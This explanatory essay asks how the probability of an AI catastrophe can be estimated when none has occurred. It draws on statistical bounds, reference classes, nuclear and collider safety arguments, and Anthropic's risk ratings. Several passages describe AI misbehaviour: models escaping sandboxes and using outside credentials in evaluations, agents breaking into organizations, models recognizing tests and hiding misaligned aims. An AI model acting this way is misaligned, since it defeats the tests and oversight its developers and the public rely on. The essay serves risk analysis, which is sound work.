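Suppose someone gives a new model a 5% chance of having a disposition that would cause a catastrophe under a certain condition, such as a chance to escape supervision for good. Let q be the chance that a single request creates that condition. If a model with the disposition always acts on it, the probability of the disposition after n safe requests is

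0.05(1 − q)^n/(0.05(1 − q)^n + 0.95).

| Chance that a request creates the condition (q) | Probability of the disposition after 1 billion safe requests | After 100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.9% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10 billion | 4.5% | 0.0002% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| Zero | 5% | 5% |

If no request so far could have created the condition, q is zero and the starting figure of 5% doesn't change. A starting figure of 0.01% or 50% wouldn't change either. The starting figure is an assumption, and the requests provide no evidence for or against it.

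The rule of three still bounds the probability of a catastrophe for requests like the past ones, but it gives no bound once a condition absent from those requests arises, perhaps because a company has given the model new tools or less supervision. Releasing the model in stages has the same weakness, since each stage adds evidence only about the conditions that occur in it.

More requests of the same sort would leave the probability at 5%, but tests that imitate the condition could change it. If each test had an independent 10% chance of bringing out the disposition in a model that has it, thirty clean tests would lower the probability from 5% to about 0.2%. This assumes that the model doesn't recognize the imitation, and the testers would need evidence for the 10% figure.

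### Earlier models as trials

If training is the random draw, each model counts as one trial. Suppose companies have released 30 models and none has caused a catastrophe. The upper bound is just under 10% per release, the same as for 30 software updates without a failure. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next ten releases would be 63%. Models that share data and training methods may tend to fail together, which would raise the bound.

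Counting years gives an even weaker bound. Popular chatbots have existed for almost four years, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Four years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes per year, which corresponds to about a 53% chance of at least one in the coming year.

Even these weak bounds require the earlier models to have been trials of the same danger, an assumption that conflicts with premise 3. Suppose 30 people have safely crossed a frozen lake, one at a time. If the ice stays the same, their crossings bound the risk for the next person but not for a truck. They do rule out very thin ice, but judging how much that lowers the truck's risk requires knowing how ice bears heavier loads, which can't be learned by counting more pedestrians.

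AI systems have already crossed one such threshold. A chatbot that can only write text can answer any number of requests without breaking into a computer network. The agents that broke into real organizations in 2026 could run programs, so a text-only chatbot's safe record had put no bound on the probability that they would do this.

A serious objection to premise 3 is that abilities often grow in small steps. If heavier and heavier loads cross the lake, an observer can listen for cracks before the truck arrives. Similarly, if each AI model is only slightly more capable than the last, and dangerous tendencies first appear in mild forms, earlier models provide evidence about the next one.

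Earlier models are worth studying, but their record does not restore the bound. The order of the trials now matters, so they are not exchangeable, and estimating the risk requires a curve that connects mild failures in weak models to catastrophic ones in strong models. Astronomers do something similar with asteroids, but they can count objects of many sizes, including large ones. For AI, the curve would have to extend to abilities that nobody has observed. It would underestimate the risk if a model became able to hide its failures, and overestimate it if more capable models turned out to be easier to control.

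Premise 3 is also conditional. A catastrophe might come from something that present systems can already do, such as making the same mistake in a lot of important software. Past exposure would then count, subject to the usual four conditions. We can't tell from a clean record which kind of danger we face, because we would expect a clean record both if the danger needs new abilities and if there is no danger.

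### A series that ends with its first event

Premise 4 adds nothing to the case against a bound, which rests on the other three premises. Nobody will ever count several human extinctions, but an upper bound doesn't require any events. A series that would stop at its first failure still builds up a clean record until then, which is how 200,000 years of human survival limit the risk of natural extinction. If every new AI system posed the same risk, a record of safe releases would limit that risk in the same way.

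Human extinction would leave nobody to correct an estimate of its probability. By contrast, the loss of Challenger discredited NASA's estimate that a shuttle flight had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, and engineers used what they learned on later flights.

A smaller disaster could also end the series of comparable trials. If an AI system killed a million people, the survivors could count the event, but governments would probably change how companies build and use AI, so the following year would no longer be a trial of the same kind.

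### Splitting the path into steps

Engineers often estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into steps that have happened before. Developers can also collect data on some steps toward an AI catastrophe, such as how often agents leave their test environments, how often monitors catch them, and how long the ones that monitors miss go unnoticed.

Counts of how often each step has occurred do not determine the chance that all of them occur together. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and each has occurred in 10% of the cases where it could have. If the steps are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. If one underlying ability produces all three, a system that manages any of them will manage the rest, and the chance is 1 in 10. In practice, the final step also has a count of zero, as it does in a nuclear crisis that ends peacefully.

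Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) splits the path to catastrophe into premises and gives each a provisional, subjective probability. His overall estimate in May 2022 was above 10% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith warns that using more premises may lower the result, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. If they give each one 80%, five premises yield 33% and ten yield 11%. The estimate could also be too low because a catastrophe could happen without all of his premises being true. Splitting the estimate into premises makes it easier to criticize, but it still rests on judgment rather than observed frequencies.

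It also requires a list of paths to catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that no such list exists for the most advanced AI, because many possible harms have never happened and nobody has thought of them. Even a simple insurance model, which assumes that events arrive at a certain rate and that each causes a loss of random size, requires someone to know roughly what could go wrong. The paper calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem.

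One proposed remedy is for one group to write detailed scenarios and for insurance underwriters to repeatedly estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The U.S. government already does part of this for terrorism. In a 2024 questionnaire, it asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium over Atlanta, and it specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind. Insurers can estimate the damage without an earlier bomb because they know which buildings they cover. The government did not ask them how likely the bomb was. For an AI scenario, underwriters would have to estimate the likelihood too, and their estimates would still leave out any scenario nobody had thought of.

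### Different classes, different numbers

Some researchers accept that AI has no exact precedent and look for the closest ones. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for human extinction caused by superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across a very wide range of tasks. The classes give the following starting estimates for a 50-year period:

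| Reference class | What the estimate uses | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Inventions that ended humanity (none) | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Recalls and serious defects | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Extrapolation from critical incidents | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
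| Other suspected extinction risks | Estimates for asteroids, supernovas, bioweapons and others | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. The figures also vary widely within a class, depending on which species are included alongside humans, even when the extinctions counted are the same. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived, so a class containing only humans gives 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape is 6.25%. Humans are also one of about 450 primate species, and the average for a primate is 0.11%.

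Earlier inventions come closest to an ordinary zero-event record, because none that once looked threatening has ended humanity. Freitas-Groff calculates that this record would have less than a 1% chance if the risk per invention were above 5.5% in one calculation, or 48.7% in another. The first figure implies about 81 trials, counting each invention separately, and the second implies about seven, counting whole categories of invention. At the rule's usual 95% level, the bounds are about 3.6% and 35%. The bound therefore changes about tenfold depending on what counts as an invention, and deciding which inventions would have seemed threatening at the time is also subjective.

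The estimate also depends on how the classes are combined. Freitas-Groff's arithmetic average over all of them is 3.75%, while the geometric average, which gives small numbers more influence, is 0.03%. Across different ways of weighing and interpreting the classes, the estimates for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Such exercises give a starting point for judgment, as Freitas-Groff says, but not an upper bound. Some people dismiss them as reference-class tennis, in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff fairly replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which classes a high or low estimate relies on. Someone who gives a high number may be relying on what humans did to other animals, and someone who gives a very low one on asteroids, and each can then explain why AI resembles the chosen case.

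### The case that no class fits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class. They treat how useful a reference class is as a matter of degree. Past experience is a highly reliable guide to a coin toss. For car accidents, the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate.

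Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has suggested that a Greek exit from the euro could be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction through AI is far more unusual. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these cases helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which they regard as the central uncertainties.

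They argue that a forecaster's good record does not solve the problem, because the record belongs to a reference class too. If someone who is excellent at predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe the prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids, because scientists can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would ruin harvests around the world. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and governance. They object to governments restricting AI based on probabilities that nobody can justify to the people the restrictions would burden, though they do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events.

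This objection also applies to low estimates, since methods that cannot justify 10% cannot justify 0.01% either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it does not reduce the risk. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but that compares two probabilities for which, by their own account, no reference class exists.

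*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) also treats the difference as one of degree, but it argues that risk managers, who often have only imprecise and disputed probabilities from expert opinion, have to use them when doing nothing also carries risks. The engineers who opposed the launch of Challenger had no large statistical trials either, but they did have eroded seals from the same vehicle. Evidence so closely related to the feared event is harder to find for a system nobody has built.

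### Evidence other than counts

People who accept that counting past catastrophes gives no bound still disagree about whether other evidence can settle the probability. An essay in an online forum calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at about the same value from the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical because astronomical data lead every such framework to the same narrow range. The essay argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical. Some people expect advanced systems to deceive their makers, and others expect institutions to keep such systems under control. If the history of AI so far is equally likely under both views, it doesn't change the odds between them.

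Suppose the pessimistic view gives an 80% chance of catastrophe and the optimistic view gives 1%. Someone who is 90% confident in the pessimistic view puts the overall chance at about 72%, and someone who is 10% confident in it puts the chance at about 9%. Another year of events that both views predicted equally well leaves these estimates unchanged. New evidence may even widen the gap between their estimates. If a model discovers many security flaws, one person may conclude that it could be used for attacks, and the other that it could be used to repair software.

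The essay also argues that if a catastrophe is defined as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite period of observation can confirm one, because humanity might still recover later.

A reader replied with the example of an approaching meteor. Suppose nothing has ever hit a certain Earth-sized planet, and its inhabitants see a Moon-sized object heading straight for it. They have no past impacts to count, but they understand physics and geology, so it would be absurd for them to call the probability of extinction unknowable. The reader thought AI was similar, and that an ideal reasoner could settle the question from the enormous amount of evidence we already have about algorithms, economics and politics.

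The essay's author agreed about the meteor. Its impact would be unprecedented, but the mechanism is well understood, and observations of the meteor can distinguish between competing predictions. The author answered that people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself, so more evidence will not resolve their disagreement unless their views predict different observations.

The essay is right that a large quantity of evidence is no use if it fits both views equally well. But its conclusion depends on assuming that the evidence about AI very nearly does, which is an empirical question. If a year's events were twice as probable on the optimistic view as on the pessimistic one, the two estimates would fall from 72% to 66% and from 9% to 5%. After ten such years, both would be below 2%. Ten years of equally strong evidence for the pessimistic view would bring both to about 80%.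 Modest differences in what the two views predict would therefore bring the estimates together if the evidence kept favoring the same view.

The essay recommends looking for such differences. The two sides would agree in advance on an observable event that must come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources, and on how seeing it would change their estimates. People could then at least count how often that event occurs.

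The meteor example also shows that a probability can be meaningful without a frequency-based bound. Someone who drills into the frozen lake and measures the ice can judge whether it will hold a truck, even if no truck has ever crossed. For an AI system, the corresponding evidence might come from tests, from inspecting the model or from a theory of how training shapes it. Such a probability is only as good as its basis, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) stresses that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The evidence could support a high probability or a low one, and the missing bound is no reason to expect either.

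### AI harms that people can count

Most of this difficulty disappears for harms that happen repeatedly and leave people able to record them:

| Harm | Trial | What counting can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answer to an ordinary question | One request | A bound of 3/n for the current version |
| Injury caused by a driverless car | One mile | A rate to compare with human drivers |
| Break-in by an AI agent | One run of the agent | A rate, if people notice the break-ins |
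| AI accident that kills thousands | One year of use | A weak bound, because years are few and systems change |
| Permanent loss of human control | None of the same kind | No bound |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests or effects on the economy, because these events are not unique or rare. A forecaster can therefore build a track record that is relevant to the next prediction.

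A system's track record can bound the probability of one kind of failure but not another. Suppose thousands of hospitals use copies of one AI model to read scans. A million correct readings put an upper bound on the model's error rate on similar scans, but not on the chance that it has a hidden fault that a change in scanning equipment would trigger in every copy at once.

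## What a stated low probability of AI catastrophe rests on

When nobody can count catastrophes, a claim that their risk is "very low" has to come from an argument. The argument may use a physical theory, a model of how a system can fail, or the judgment of people who have tested it. Its conclusion holds only if the argument is sound, and Ord and colleagues give a formula that allows for the chance that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

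P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A.

A safety report normally states only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the last two figures gives a 1 in a million chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs. The total probability of catastrophe is therefore just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the stated figure.

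Under the same two assumptions, a lower stated risk soon makes no difference to the total:

| Stated risk | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 1 million |

The last row is a real example. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at an Oxford conference.

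A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be wrong without deserving retraction. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on calculating them correctly. The model or the theory behind it can also be wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Before anyone knew about radioactive heating, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old.

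If an argument puts the risk at 1 in a billion, the true risk can be at most 1 in a billion lower, but it could be far higher. Allowing for mistakes in the argument therefore tends to raise the estimate, even if they are just as likely to mean the risk is lower. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. If an argument gives a 99% chance of catastrophe, but has a 10% chance of being flawed and the risk would then be 5%, the overall risk is about 90%.

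The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument for safety is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so finding a mistake in a safety report doesn't make a catastrophe likely. The estimate depends on what else people know about the danger.

### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. One fear was that RHIC might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

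That analysis took around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. If the chance of disaster after an error was above about 1 in 1.5 million, the possibility of error would then add more to the probability of disaster than the stated 2 in a billion.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) had already run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had ignored survivorship. But their upper bound on the risk, 1 in a trillion per year, was lower than the original figure, and if Thomas is right about survivorship, ignoring it was not a mistake. So this example supports the claim that experts overlook possible flaws, but not that the true risk was much higher than they said.

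The LHC analysis used three arguments about black holes to reduce the chance of a fatal mistake. Any black holes the collider made would evaporate almost immediately. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced the same danger on Earth. If they lost their charge, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

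If each of three arguments has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all three, the chance that they all fail is about 1 in 1,000, and adding more arguments vulnerable to the same mistake won't reduce it below that.

Ord and colleagues also worked backward from an acceptable risk. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, the chance of it killing all 6.5 billion people then alive must be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The LHC has collided protons since 2009 without harm, but this was practically certain whether the risk was 1 in 10 million or 1 in a billion, so it doesn't show which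 figure is closer to the truth.

### Nuclear models and the accidents that followed

Nuclear reactors have run long enough to test some modeled probabilities of core damage, which is fuel damage severe enough that escaping radioactive material could significantly affect the public. Engineers estimate the frequency of core damage by probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the sequences of failures that could lead to it and combine the failure rates of the pumps, valves and power supplies involved.

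The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, compared the models with the accident record after the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan:

| Basis of the estimate | Core damage per 10,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Count of 11 accidents worldwide, including early reactors | 8 |
| Count of 6 accidents, with Fukushima as three | 4 |
| Count of 3 accidents, with Fukushima as one | 2 |
| Count of 1 accident in the United States | 3 |
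| Models of 61 operating U.S. reactors | 0.04 to 1 |
| Models of new reactor designs | 0.0004 to 0.02 |

More core-damage events have occurred than models predicted, but how many more depends on what is counted. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses 3 to 5 events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. At a modeled rate of 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, which it calls the most conservative figure for the common light-water type, the expected number would be 1 to 1.5. The chance of at least 3 events would be between 8% and 19%. The chance of at least 5 would be 2% or less, but reaching 5 requires counting Fukushima's three meltdowns separately, although a single tsunami caused them all. The count also includes Chernobyl, which was a different type of reactor.

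A 1975 US government study, done before the country's first major reactor accident, implied core damage about once in 20,000 reactor-years, which is also the median in the NRC's later review. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in the country's 3,840 reactor-years was 0.19, and the chance of at least one was about 17%. There was one, at Three Mile Island in 1979. This suggests, but does not prove, that the models were too optimistic, perhaps by a factor of several. The Shuttle managers' estimate was much further off, too low by a factor of over a thousand.

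The NRC does not accept the counts as a basis for regulation. It argues that reactors are not exchangeable, because designs and sites differ and operators have made many changes after past accidents. A modern reactor may well be safer than the average one in the record. But this argument makes the models harder to test, because after each improvement, some of the past experience that could have contradicted them no longer applies. Confirming the lowest figure for a new design, 1 in 25 million per year, would take 75 million reactor-years without core damage by the rule of three.

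According to the NRC, the models' usual uncertainty ranges, which often span a factor of ten or more, cover doubts about the inputs but not about the models themselves, and exclude sabotage and aging. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) criticizes the assumption that the events that start an accident are independent of the state of the reactor's protections. For example, if operators are more likely to make a serious mistake while a backup pump is out of service, multiplying the overall probabilities of the mistake and the outage gives too low a result.

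Even with thousands of reactor-years of data, a Bayesian estimate based on zero events depends heavily on the prior. No U.S. reactor has had a large release of radioactive material before people nearby could take protective action. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 1,280 per reactor-year, but the NRC's Bayesian calculation gives a 95% limit of about 1 in 10,000.

### From "very low" to "low"

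The AI company Anthropic publishes ratings of the risk that its models will contribute to a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", based on capability tests, audits, monitoring and experience with similar models. According to the report, this evidence was strongly reassuring about schemes that would require a model to act reliably and avoid detection for a long time, but less so about harmful one-off actions. Anthropic gave almost the same rating in February 2026.

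In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes the models' tests, calls the risk "low rather than very low". Anthropic's stated reason was greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It kept the rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and in its assessment of Mythos 5.2 in November.

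These ratings are judgments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out the reasoning as a series of claims. One is that a serious, hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behavior is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it "unlikely".
- Experience with training designed to produce bad behavior makes it "somewhat unlikely".
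- The particular training used for these models makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- The tests of the models' alignment make it "unlikely".

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four lines of evidence, which is reasonable only if they are largely independent. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If each line of evidence independently moves someone from even odds to its figure, together they bring the probability down to about 2%. If all four rest on the same underlying evidence, the probability stays at 20%. Experience with earlier models also counts only if the new model resembles them, which is the reference class problem again.

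The report lists ways it could be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, or recognize tests more often. Their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Some misalignment might appear only in unusual situations and be harder to find than expected. All of these contribute to P(not A) in the formula.

For AI safety arguments, that probability is clearly much higher than 1 in 1,000. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the report's four ratings worsened, though neither rose above "low". One was the misalignment rating. The other, for known chemical and biological weapons, changed after Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. During that time, the safeguard was weaker than the company thought. But nobody reported a catastrophe as a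 result, so P(X|not A) may still be small.

Outsiders have mostly agreed with the ratings but criticized how Anthropic reached them. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, a research group that tests AI models, questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment but says that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". He objects more strongly to its rating for automated AI research. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3, and he thinks Anthropic therefore can't be confident that the speedup stayed below the threshold.

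### Measurements behind the judgment

Some of the evidence behind the ratings comes from counting. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model from affecting anything outside it. The model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

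With that many scenarios, chance alone cannot explain the fall in the escape rate, but Mythos 5.2 might have escaped less often because it recognized the tests. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its sister model remarked more often than other recent Claude models that a task might be a test. If Mythos 5.2 behaved well in every scenario it recognized and otherwise escaped as often as Mythos 5, it would have to recognize about 92% of the scenarios to reach its 3.1% escape rate. Opus 5.5 had almost the same escape rate, 3.3%, and was less suspicious of being tested, so the improvement is probably mostly real.

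There is no established way to convert 3.1% into a probability of catastrophe. Doing so would require knowing how often a model gets such an opportunity in real use, what it does after escaping, and how often people stop it. Even an accurate estimate of how often a rare output occurs would supply only one of the quantities needed.

Safety engineers have a broader objection. Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear regulation has formally used them since 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that safety cases for advanced AI tend to argue that a model is safe because its developer found no problems before release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design,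 and that tests are only part of the evidence. They want AI developers to identify hazards from the start and adjust training to address them, for example by limiting a model's knowledge of dangerous weapons.

This would help most where developers know what a change in training does. Removing information about a weapon makes it plausible that the model knows less about it. It's much harder to say which training decisions prevent a model from hiding its aims, so the argument about that danger would still depend heavily on tests.

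### Bands instead of exact numbers

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the nuclear method for AI. Assessors trace the ways a model's abilities could harm society, then estimate how likely and how severe each one is. They choose from broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there isn't enough data for exact probabilities. They record their evidence and assumptions in a workbook, which combines the estimates into a report card.

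The main difference from nuclear power is the source of the inputs. Many reactors use similar pumps, so engineers can count how often they fail. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that one can't easily divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, and that it may fail in new ways. The bands are therefore based mostly on judgment, informed by tests, even though the procedure resembles a calculation from data.

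Probability ranges also widen quickly when they are multiplied. If a path to catastrophe has three steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of the whole path lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. An assessor who reports only the geometric middle of that range, about 1 in 30,000, hides the fact that the probability could be about thirty times higher or lower. The total across all paths also leaves out any path that nobody listed.

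*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that most public attempts to estimate AI risk, including those by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, largely measure what models can do. The paper treats these measurements as inputs to a risk estimate, since harm also depends on who uses the model and what safeguards exist. A company can therefore assign a model to a high capability level without saying how probable a catastrophe is.

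### Limits on acceptable risk

Touzet and colleagues describe one way to use risk estimates in regulation. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with limits set in advance. Policymakers would set those limits, because how much risk to accept is a political question. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, say that the criteria for acceptable risk still need work.

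Nuclear regulators already use such numbers. The NRC treats a change to a plant as small if it raises the modeled frequency of core damage by less than 1 in a million per reactor-year. It deliberately keeps the boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable changes vague, and doesn't base its decision on the number alone. Comparing the same plant before and after a change is more reliable than estimating its total risk, because many of the model's errors affect both figures equally and cancel out.

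AI developers could make similar comparisons between successive models, such as the fall in escapes from 39% to 3.1%. But the errors cancel only if they are the same for both models, and they aren't if one model recognizes more tests than the other.

The formula's second term also makes a strict limit hard to meet. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, and a developer's safety argument has a 10% chance of being flawed. The developer would have to show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 even if the argument is flawed. That requires separate evidence, such as evidence that a safeguard works whether or not the model is aligned. Refining the original argument wouldn't be enough unless it made a flaw far less likely.

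### Forecasts by experts

Another approach is to ask people to estimate the probability. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other forecasting questions, put it at 0.38%.

These figures are also judgments, and the medians differ by a factor of eight. Spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, they correspond to yearly risks of human extinction from AI of about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,500. The lower risk, which comes from the superforecasters, is close to the NRC's median yearly risk of core damage at a single U.S. reactor.

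Survival to 2100 will barely help us decide between the superforecasters' forecast and the experts'. The superforecasters' forecast implies a 99.62% probability that AI will not have ended humanity by then, and the experts' implies 97%, so observing that outcome would shift the odds between the two by less than 3%. Earlier forecasts about AI's progress could show who understands the technology better, but someone who is right about progress can still be wrong about extinction.

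The forecasts are also consistent with Anthropic's ratings, because they cover every AI system through the end of the century, while each rating covers certain models from one company. If each of 30 releases carried an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, which many people would call low, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 3%.

### Whether to publish a number

The best reason to publish numbers is that words such as "low" are too vague to check or compare. When Anthropic changed its rating from "very low" to "low", its estimate might have risen by half or a hundredfold. Readers can't add up "low" risks from several companies or tell whether any one risk exceeds a limit. Touzet and colleagues argue that decision-makers need estimates of likelihood and harm to weigh a risk against its benefits. thezvi has a related complaint about the biological tests. He wants to know in advance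 what result would have crossed Anthropic's threshold.

But readers may mistake a published number for a measurement, and compare a stated 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI model causes a catastrophe with an accident rate based on thousands of accidents. The NRC tells readers to be wary of several significant digits in results that are uncertain by orders of magnitude. A company also has an interest in a low figure, and Ord and colleagues note that people who want a particular answer tend to build models that provide it. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that governments might restrict people's freedom based on a number nobody can justify.

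But using a vague word like "low" doesn't remove the bias or the uncertainty. A company that wants to reassure people can choose "low" as easily as 1 in 10,000, and critics will find "low" harder to dispute. Avoiding false precision is a good reason to publish a range and say whether it comes from counts, a model or judgment. The NRC asks its analysts for realistic estimates and leaves caution to decision-makers, and the same rule would be sensible for AI risk estimates.

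A company should also publish its estimate of the formula's second term. Suppose it estimates a risk of 1 in 10,000 if its argument is sound, a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a risk of 1% if it is flawed. The total risk is about 1 in 900, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possible flaw, so critics could then concentrate on the 10% and the 1%.
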